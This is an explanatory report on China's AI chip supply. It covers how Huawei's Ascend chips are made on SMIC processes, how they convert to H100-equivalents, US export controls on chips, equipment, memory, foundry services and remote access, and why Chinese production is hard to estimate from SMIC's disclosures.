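# China's AI chip supply: how it is estimated, why it is hard to verify, and how far it limits frontier AI

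## How an AI chip is made, and who makes one in China

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Chinese AI developers use chips that Chinese companies design and make, as well as foreign chips that are imported legally or smuggled in. They also rent time on chips in foreign data centres. US export controls restrict the foreign chips, along with the machines and memory that Chinese factories need to make their own.

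Nobody publishes how many AI chips China produces. Governments and researchers have to estimate the number, usually by counting something used early in production, such as silicon wafers or memory, and calculating how many finished chips would result. The total matters for judging how well the export controls work and how soon Chinese developers could train more capable models.

### From design to data centre

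Making an AI chip begins with designing the layout of its billions of transistors, the switches that carry out the arithmetic, and the wiring between them. HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the electronics company Huawei, designs the Ascend series, the main Chinese line of AI chips. Cambricon is a smaller rival, and internet companies such as Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips. Their foreign counterpart is Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the Taipei research firm TrendForce that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, chips that internet companies design for themselves 23%, and foreign suppliers 21%, down from 34% a year earlier.

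The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world leader, and SMIC is the most advanced foundry in China. A foundry builds the circuit layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit it where the pattern allows. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

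When the layers are complete, a saw cuts the wafer into pieces of silicon called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is the yield. Working dies can go straight into finished chips or into a die bank, a stock that a company holds for later. The dies that a foundry makes in one year therefore need not match the chips that reach customers that year.

A lithography machine can expose only a limited rectangle at a time. This caps a single processor die at about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that published an analysis of Huawei's chip production in 2026. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that has become the standard unit of comparison, is close to the cap at 814 mm². Designers who want more silicon therefore put several dies in one chip, as Nvidia has done since 2024 with its Blackwell generation. Smaller dies also generally give better yields, according to *How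 Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

The processor also needs fast memory, which other factories make. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical connections. Stacking fits a lot of capacity into a small area beside the processor, and a very wide connection moves the data. The alternative is LPDDR, a cheaper, slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI describes CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller one, as only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. The established suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Export controls have cut Chinese chip companies off from these suppliers' latest AI memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

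Packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks by mounting them on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Huawei engineers, describes the package of the chip generally known as the Ascend 910C as containing two identical processor dies and eight memory stacks. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure can waste good dies and good memory. China is comparatively strong in packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, though a large AI package is harder to assemble than most of what those firms have handled.

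"Chip" can mean a bare die or the finished package. AI chips are normally counted by package, so the 910C, which contains two processor dies, counts as one chip.

Finished chips then go into servers. In CloudMatrix384, the Huawei system that Zuo and colleagues describe, each server holds eight Ascend chips and four general-purpose processors. Forty-eight such servers fill twelve racks, and four more racks hold the switches that connect all 384 chips. Newer machines are denser. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* list 64 Ascend 950DT chips in a single cabinet at about 100 kW, and its *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* list eight in a server that draws up to 14.5 kW. Both work out to more than 1.5 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment.

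### Process nodes without the newest machines

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and have names such as 7 nm or 5 nm. These names once referred to a physical dimension but are now closer to brand names, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, which it calls N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

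Much of that gap comes from the wavelength of light that lithography machines use, which helps determine the finest pattern they can print. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light and can print lines no closer together than roughly 80 nm in a single exposure.

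A factory can get below that limit with multipatterning. One method splits a dense pattern across several masks and exposes the same layer once for each, so that every new set of lines falls into the gaps of the last. Another prints a coarse pattern once and multiplies it chemically. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reconstructed a case of the second kind from cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3. It runs as follows:

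- The machine prints parallel lines that repeat every 128 nm.
- The factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line itself. Two thin walls remain where one line stood, and the spacing falls to 64 nm.
- A second round of coating and removal brings the spacing down to 32 nm, which matches the roughly 32 nm that the teardown found between the chip's fins, the upright ridges that form its transistors.

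The name for this is self-aligned quadruple patterning. Further exposures usually have to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Every extra exposure takes time on a scarce machine, and every extra coating or etching step can misplace a line or introduce a defect. The same fab therefore produces fewer wafers, and fewer of the dies on them work. SMIC also increases density in other ways that have drawbacks. For instance, Ahmad and Wagner found only two fins in each transistor, which saves area but reduces the current the transistor can drive.

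SMIC's N+2 process, in the 7 nm class, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023 (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*), and N+3 followed in late 2025. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by TechInsights, another teardown firm, places N+3 significantly behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner match it to TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Some of N+3's wires are closer together than those in Intel's much newer 18A process, repeating every 32.5 nm rather than every 36 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner warn that this number is cherry-picked. N+3 is sometimes labelled "5 nm class", which looks generous.

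Density is also a poor predictor of power use. In the same teardown, an Apple low-power core outperformed Huawei's fastest phone core by 20% on integer work while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

The Kirin 9030 phone chip measures about 140 mm², while each of the two processor dies in Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, measures about 400 mm². Epoch AI reports that the Ascend dies are made with the same N+3 process as the Kirin. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a phone on sale shows that the process works, but not how many working AI dies it produces. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20%, and SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote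 speech at Huawei's annual conference, repeated an earlier statement that mainland China will lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.

### The Ascend chips and the H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a simple count is a poor measure of total computing power. Estimators therefore use peak arithmetic speed to convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Speed is measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. A chip can do more operations a second when it uses fewer bits for each number, so a fair conversion has to compare speeds at the same number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, which mixes 16-bit with 4-bit speeds, gives a figure nearly double their own.

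Take the 910C. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, give a peak of 378.9 TFLOPS for each of its processor dies with 16-bit numbers. Two dies make 757.8. The H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS in the same format, a figure that appears in *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on programming Ascend chips. So:

757.8 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.77 H100e

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives a rounder figure of up to 800 TFLOPS, which would make the result 0.81. For the newer Ascend 950 chips, which can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI divides the 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS.

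The table applies these conversions to the four Ascend models that matter most for current estimates. The figures for the 910B and for the 910C's speed come from Xue and colleagues. The 910C's memory figures come from *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation run on the two-die chip. The 950 series figures come from Huawei's specifications and Lockwood's notes on Huawei's technical white paper. The H100's memory figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

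| Chip | Processor dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | HBM, 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.30 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | HBM, 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.77 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | Huawei "HiBL" (type uncertain), 112 or 128 GB | 1.4 or 1.6 TB/s | 0.41–0.46 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | Huawei "HiZQ" HBM, 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.41–0.52 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | HBM3, 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |

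The 950 series has a range because Huawei sells it in several speeds. In the keynote, Xu promised 1,000 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, or 0.51 H100e. But the 64-chip cabinet works out at about 919 TFLOPS per chip and the eight-chip server at about 804. These figures match the versions in the white paper that have some processor cores switched off. Using the keynote figure for every chip would overstate the slowest version's speed by about a quarter.

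The 910C beats its successor, the 950, on this measure. Huawei cut each of the two processor dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, but Lockwood's notes list the chip as made on SMIC's N+2 process. Both may be right about different batches, in which case a chip's model name doesn't show who made its dies.

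The type of memory in the 950PR is also uncertain. Huawei describes the chip's HiBL memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, because a single unconfirmed image of the chip shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM, and because CXMT was making very little HBM when the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026. This evidence is indirect, but the memory's bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s is consistent with it. If Epoch AI is right, the 950PR uses none of China's scarce HBM.

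The H100e measures peak arithmetic speed and omits several other things that determine how useful a chip is, most clearly memory bandwidth. To answer a question, a language model first processes the prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. During decode, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die and have similar H100e values, but the 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast. Measured by bandwidth alone, a 950DT equals about 1.2 H100s and a 950PR about half of one. The distortion also grows over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

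Networking is missing as well. Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 chips at about 0.4 TB/s each, while Nvidia's Blackwell racks link 72 at 0.9 TB/s each. Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei competes best. It is more doubtful about Huawei's planned systems of 8,192 chips, where the speed between two chips will depend on how far apart they are in the network. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

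Nvidia's CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand. Zuo and colleagues, however, ran DeepSeek's R1 model on CloudMatrix384 and got more output per unit of peak arithmetic than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800. But the work was done by Huawei's own engineers, who tuned for a single model and were running it rather than training it. The H100e figure probably overstates Ascend's performance, particularly for training. Leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to The Straits Times, and used domestic ones more for running finished models.

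## What US and Chinese rules let Chinese developers buy, make and rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports by listing goods that nobody may send to certain countries or buyers without a licence. It also announces how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review it may approve some. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American machines or software can need a US licence too. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China under these rules, while Macau is listed separately.

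Since October 2022 BIS has used licences to restrict finished chips, their memory, the machines that make chips, and the services of foreign foundries. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to remote access, which means renting chips in another country's data centre. Beijing also restricts chip imports, so a chip that Washington permits may still not reach a Chinese buyer.

### Finished chips

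The first broad controls, of 7 October 2022, applied to chips that met two conditions at once: a processing score of at least 4,800, and connections to other chips that carry at least 600 GB/s. BIS now calls the score total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, with 16-bit numbers:

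989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Using the 8-bit speed gives almost the same result, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100's connections were also above the limit, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with the same speed on AI arithmetic but connections of 400 GB/s. For about a year, Chinese developers could legally buy the H800, which was nearly as good as the H100.

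BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed that route by dropping the condition on connections. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres, so that designers could not escape by splitting one powerful chip into several weak ones. A data-centre chip now falls under the controls if it passes any of these tests:

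- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The last two tests define a lower tier, with a lighter procedure. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, slipped past all four. It runs at 148 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and uses a die of the H100's size, 814 mm²:

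148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 thus fell 32 TPP points below the threshold in the third test and 0.3 below the density threshold in the fourth. TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4.0 TB/s of it, more than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The H20 was therefore good for decode, where bandwidth matters most, though it was poor for training.

The US government changed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. In April Nvidia disclosed that the government now required an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and blamed the low sales on geopolitics and Chinese competition.

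The reversal over the H200 went further, because the H200 is a much stronger chip. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s, although its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and bandwidth of roughly 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

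Under the H200 licences, a maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the sales could not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. An independent US laboratory had to confirm the chips' specifications, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that it could test a sample of each batch. Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that routing the chips through the United States let the US government collect a 25% tariff. Huawei's Ascend 910C works out at about 12,100 TPP and 3.2 TB/s, so the policy offered Chinese developers a chip about 30% faster than the best one Huawei had in quantity, with 50% more memory bandwidth.

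The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, but uncertainty about an older requirement had given those buyers another way to get chips. The 2023 controls required a licence for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, rewrote parts of the same regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Exporters could then doubt whether the 2023 requirement still applied. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, some Chinese AI companies bought advanced chips through units in countries such as Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sales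 to these subsidiaries need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, and have needed one since 17 November 2023. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that others owned.

### Chipmaking equipment

From October 2022, US rules required a licence to export chipmaking equipment that the exporter knew would go to a Chinese plant making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with fin-shaped transistors. That definition covers SMIC's 7 nm-class lines but not its older 28 nm lines. Similar limits applied to memory plants, including a line width of 18 nm for DRAM, the memory stacked to make HBM.

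BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machines to the controls. The most important addition for AI chips covered deep-ultraviolet lithography machines according to their overlay, the error in aligning one exposure with another. Multipatterning depends on that alignment. The Netherlands had required export licenses for ASML's machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less since September 2023, and the American rule extended the limit to 2.4 nm for machines going to advanced plants. This covered ASML's NXT:1980i, an older model that can still make 7 nm chips. The Dutch government took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i in September 2024.

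In December 2024 BIS controlled more types of chipmaking tools and added about 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. Chinese factories kept the machines they already had, and suppliers could still sell many tools to plants that made older chips. The same lithography machine can often be used to make older or more advanced chips, so the controls are hard to enforce once it is in China. Chinese toolmakers can also replace some foreign equipment, though none sells an EUV machine.

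### Memory

Until the end of 2024 a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still buy the memory for a chip of its own. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published on 5 December, ended that for high-bandwidth memory. The threshold is a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. An HBM3 stack, the generation in the H100, moves about 819 GB/s from a footprint of roughly 11 by 11 mm:

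819 ÷ 121 ≈ 6.8 GB/s per mm²

That is more than three times the limit, and every HBM stack then in production was above it. Because the foreign direct product rule applies, SK Hynix and Samsung need licences, as Micron does. LPDDR is far below the threshold and is not restricted. This may be one reason Huawei's Ascend 950PR seems to use memory closer to LPDDR.

The rule controls HBM that is not yet packaged with a processor. Once a manufacturer has packaged the two together, the package counts as a processor and only the chip limits apply. Each H20 therefore carried 96 GB of HBM into China legally, and each licensed H200 carries 141 GB. Chinese companies could also use any HBM they had bought before December 2024, or wait for CXMT and XMC to produce more.

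### Foundry services

A Chinese designer could also have a foreign foundry make its chips. The chip rules already barred TSMC from making a controlled AI chip for a Chinese customer without a licence, but a foundry does not always know what a die is for or whose product it will end up in. After TSMC dies were found in Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS shifted the burden of proof to foundries.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025, makes foundries and packaging companies presume that any logic chip at 16 or 14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is approved by BIS or counts as authorised. They can also overcome it if the chip is confirmed to have fewer than 30 billion transistors, either by a BIS-approved packaging company or by the foundry,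 which must then package the chip itself outside China. For chips without HBM, the limit rises in 2027 and again in 2029.

Nvidia's A100, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, 30 billion would take up about 460 mm². A phone processor fits easily under that limit, but a die the size of the Ascend 910C's, at 665 mm², does not. The packaging company matters because a designer could otherwise order small dies that each pass the test and join them later.

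In April 2026 BIS extended chip designers' deadline to apply for approval until 31 December. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. The November 2026 rule then removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are based in, or have a parent company in, a country that faces a licence requirement. Chinese companies can still order older or smaller chips abroad. They depend on SMIC and other Chinese foundries for large AI dies, and the United States can slow those foundries only through the equipment controls.

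### Remote access

For years these rules did not apply to renting. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Beijing company that was not allowed to own them. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The administration then acted by regulation.

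BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies but may change after public comments close on 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The text uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the official term.

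The rule has two separate licence requirements. One depends on who uses a data centre's computing power, and the other on which country the chips go to.

| | Data centres serving Chinese companies | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| What triggers it | Knowledge that the data centre will give significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau | The destination itself, because of the risk of diversion |
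| Computing-power threshold | More than 12 million TPP | None beyond the limits for each chip |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, if the required reports are filed |

The first requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A Norwegian data centre that rents a large cluster to a Chinese developer needs a licence under the first requirement only, while a Thai bank that buys chips for its own use needs one under the second. An American cloud company in Malaysia needs no licence under the second if the reports are in order, but still needs one under the first if it serves Chinese customers on a large enough scale. Some press accounts confused the two requirements or misread them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the first as covering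 data centres in countries under arms embargoes. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) distinguishes the two correctly.

Twelve million TPP is not much computing power by the standards of frontier AI. The AI Diffusion Rule had set a limit of 790 million TPP for some countries, which the law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equated with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That makes about 15,800 TPP each, the same as an H100, so:

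12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Fewer than five racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips would be enough. A developer that rented 760 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A site below the threshold could still run finished models for many users or support smaller experiments.

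According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule deals with operators who might spread chips across sites by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a single system. Unlinked sites appear to count separately. A developer might therefore rent several of them for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions, but a large training run needs chips that can constantly exchange data.

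The control still legally applies to the hardware, because BIS regulates exports and not computing services as such. An exporter needs a licence if it knows at the time of sale that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to Chinese companies. If a data centre abroad already has the chips and later starts to supply such compute, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence.

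A data centre that provided significant compute to these companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application is not enough. Johnson linked the 90 days to pending chip sales, but shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional period of 30 days. BIS will review data-centre applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, so how much rented capacity China loses depends on BIS's future decisions. Operators may also dispute the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster considers several of these statements "contestable", and the deployments relied on a position that BIS had held since 2009.

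The largest loophole is probably the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. Several of China's largest buyers of AI chips run huge recommender systems and also train language models, and the same chips can do both. The exemption works as intended only if the data centre's operator knows what the customer is running.

### Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's halt

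Beijing began closing the Chinese market to the H20 while Washington was reopening it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing did not publish these instructions as rules, so most of the evidence for them comes from press reports, though Nvidia's tiny H20 revenue that autumn is also consistent with them.

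The H200 met a similar block at first, but by August 2026 the Chinese government was admitting some of the chips under case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, without naming a source, and adds that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that they had to stay in Hong Kong, and that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. A company with a US licence for 100,000 chips could therefore end up using far fewer.

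On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The Hopper generation includes the H20 and H200. Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

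The announcement came the day after BIS released the remote access rule, and days after the resignation of Jensen Huang, who as chief executive had lobbied for the H200 sales. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The timing and Jones's remark suggest political caution, though weak demand or Beijing's import licences could also have contributed. Kress announced no change in US licensing policy, so Nvidia could in principle resume sales. For now Nvidia legally supplies no new Hopper chips to China, though the January rule would allow many. On the day of the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures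 Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Supporters of the controls point to what China could do with the computing power. In the November rule, BIS says the uses of advanced models it wants to hinder include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". On this view, every chip that China cannot buy or rent leaves its developers and military with less computing power, at least until Chinese factories can replace it.

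Huang argued the opposite while he ran Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the spirit and government support to develop faster. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reports. When Nvidia loses a sale, the revenue goes to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips. Each developer who moves to Huawei's CANN software also makes it easier for the next one to leave Nvidia's CUDA.

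Market shares partly support Huang's argument. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips already led the market, which is consistent with TrendForce's forecast of a shrinking foreign share. But the fall in foreign sales would raise the domestic share even if Chinese factories made no extra chips. China's total computing power depends on whether the controls increased domestic production, and there is reason to doubt that they did in the short run. However many orders Huawei has, it can't make more chips if SMIC lacks machines and CXMT lacks HBM capacity. The equipment and memory controls are meant to cause those shortages. Huang's argument is stronger over five or ten years, which is long enough for extra revenue to pay for new tools and for software habits to change.

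Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. When Washington did allow the H20 and the H200, Beijing kept most of them out. This weakens Huang's remedy of selling more chips to China, which only works if the Chinese government lets companies buy them. It also weakens the case for the chip controls, because if Beijing would have kept many of the chips out anyway, the controls reduce China's supply by less than the number of banned chips suggests.

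## Why Chinese chip production is hard to see, and what exactly to count

How much the export controls hurt China depends on how many AI chips Chinese companies can make themselves. Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's chip numbers fairly well because it is a listed company that publishes audited accounts and reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold. For the Blackwell generation, this method gives about 2.5 million chips by October 2025, not counting China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the number at 3 million, so the estimate was about 15% too low.

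Analysts can check estimates of Nvidia's output against other records. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processor dies, publishes its revenue every month and breaks it down by process node every quarter. Large customers such as Microsoft and Meta report their capital spending, and Taiwan and South Korea publish monthly trade figures. A badly wrong estimate would probably contradict at least one of these.

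Estimates have larger errors when companies disclose less. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite images of two huge data centres. A month later Amazon announced 1.4 million. Huawei publishes no total that could correct an estimate. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures.

Some Chinese companies are much more open. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai and, like Huawei, depends on SMIC, reported producing 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, describes domestic production as easier to count than smuggling because companies report numbers. But in ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power that Chinese chip designers have supplied.

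### What SMIC's accounts show

SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and publishes a lot. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.3 billion, broken down by region, wafer size and product type (smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive chips). It also gives the number of wafers SMIC produced (10.1 million), sold (9.7 million) and held in stock at year-end (1.6 million).

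The revenue breakdown has no split by process node and no category for AI or data-centre chips, so any revenue from Ascend dies must be inside another category. The list of current research projects includes nothing more advanced than 28 nm, although by then Huawei had been selling phones with 7 nm-class SMIC chips for more than two years.

The wafer totals are too large to reveal much about AI chips. SMIC counts in "8-inch equivalents", in which one 12-inch wafer, the size that advanced chips use, counts as 2.25. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the third quarter of 2026, gives a capacity of 1,116,800 of these a month:

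1,116,800 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 496,000 twelve-inch wafers a month

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, or 4% of the total. SMIC reported that its factories ran at an average of 97.3% of capacity. If the machines making Ascend dies stood idle half the time, that average would fall by only two percentage points.

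SMIC's customer figures are a more useful clue. Its largest customer accounted for 8.0% of its 2025 revenue, or about $746 million. If Huawei buys in its own name, it paid SMIC at most that much for phone and AI chips together. At an assumed $10,000 per advanced wafer, that would buy about 6,200 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Huawei may order through several companies or pay much less per wafer, or SMIC may make far fewer advanced wafers than SemiAnalysis thinks, and the accounts are consistent with all three explanations.

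SMIC used to disclose more. In its 2020 annual report, it reported installed capacity for 15,000 wafers with fin-shaped transistors, the kind in its 14 nm and newer chips, and said that a second generation had entered trial production. According to Shilov's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node*, it later combined its 14 nm and 28 nm revenue. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, found that SMIC dropped the breakdown by node altogether from its first-quarter 2022 results.

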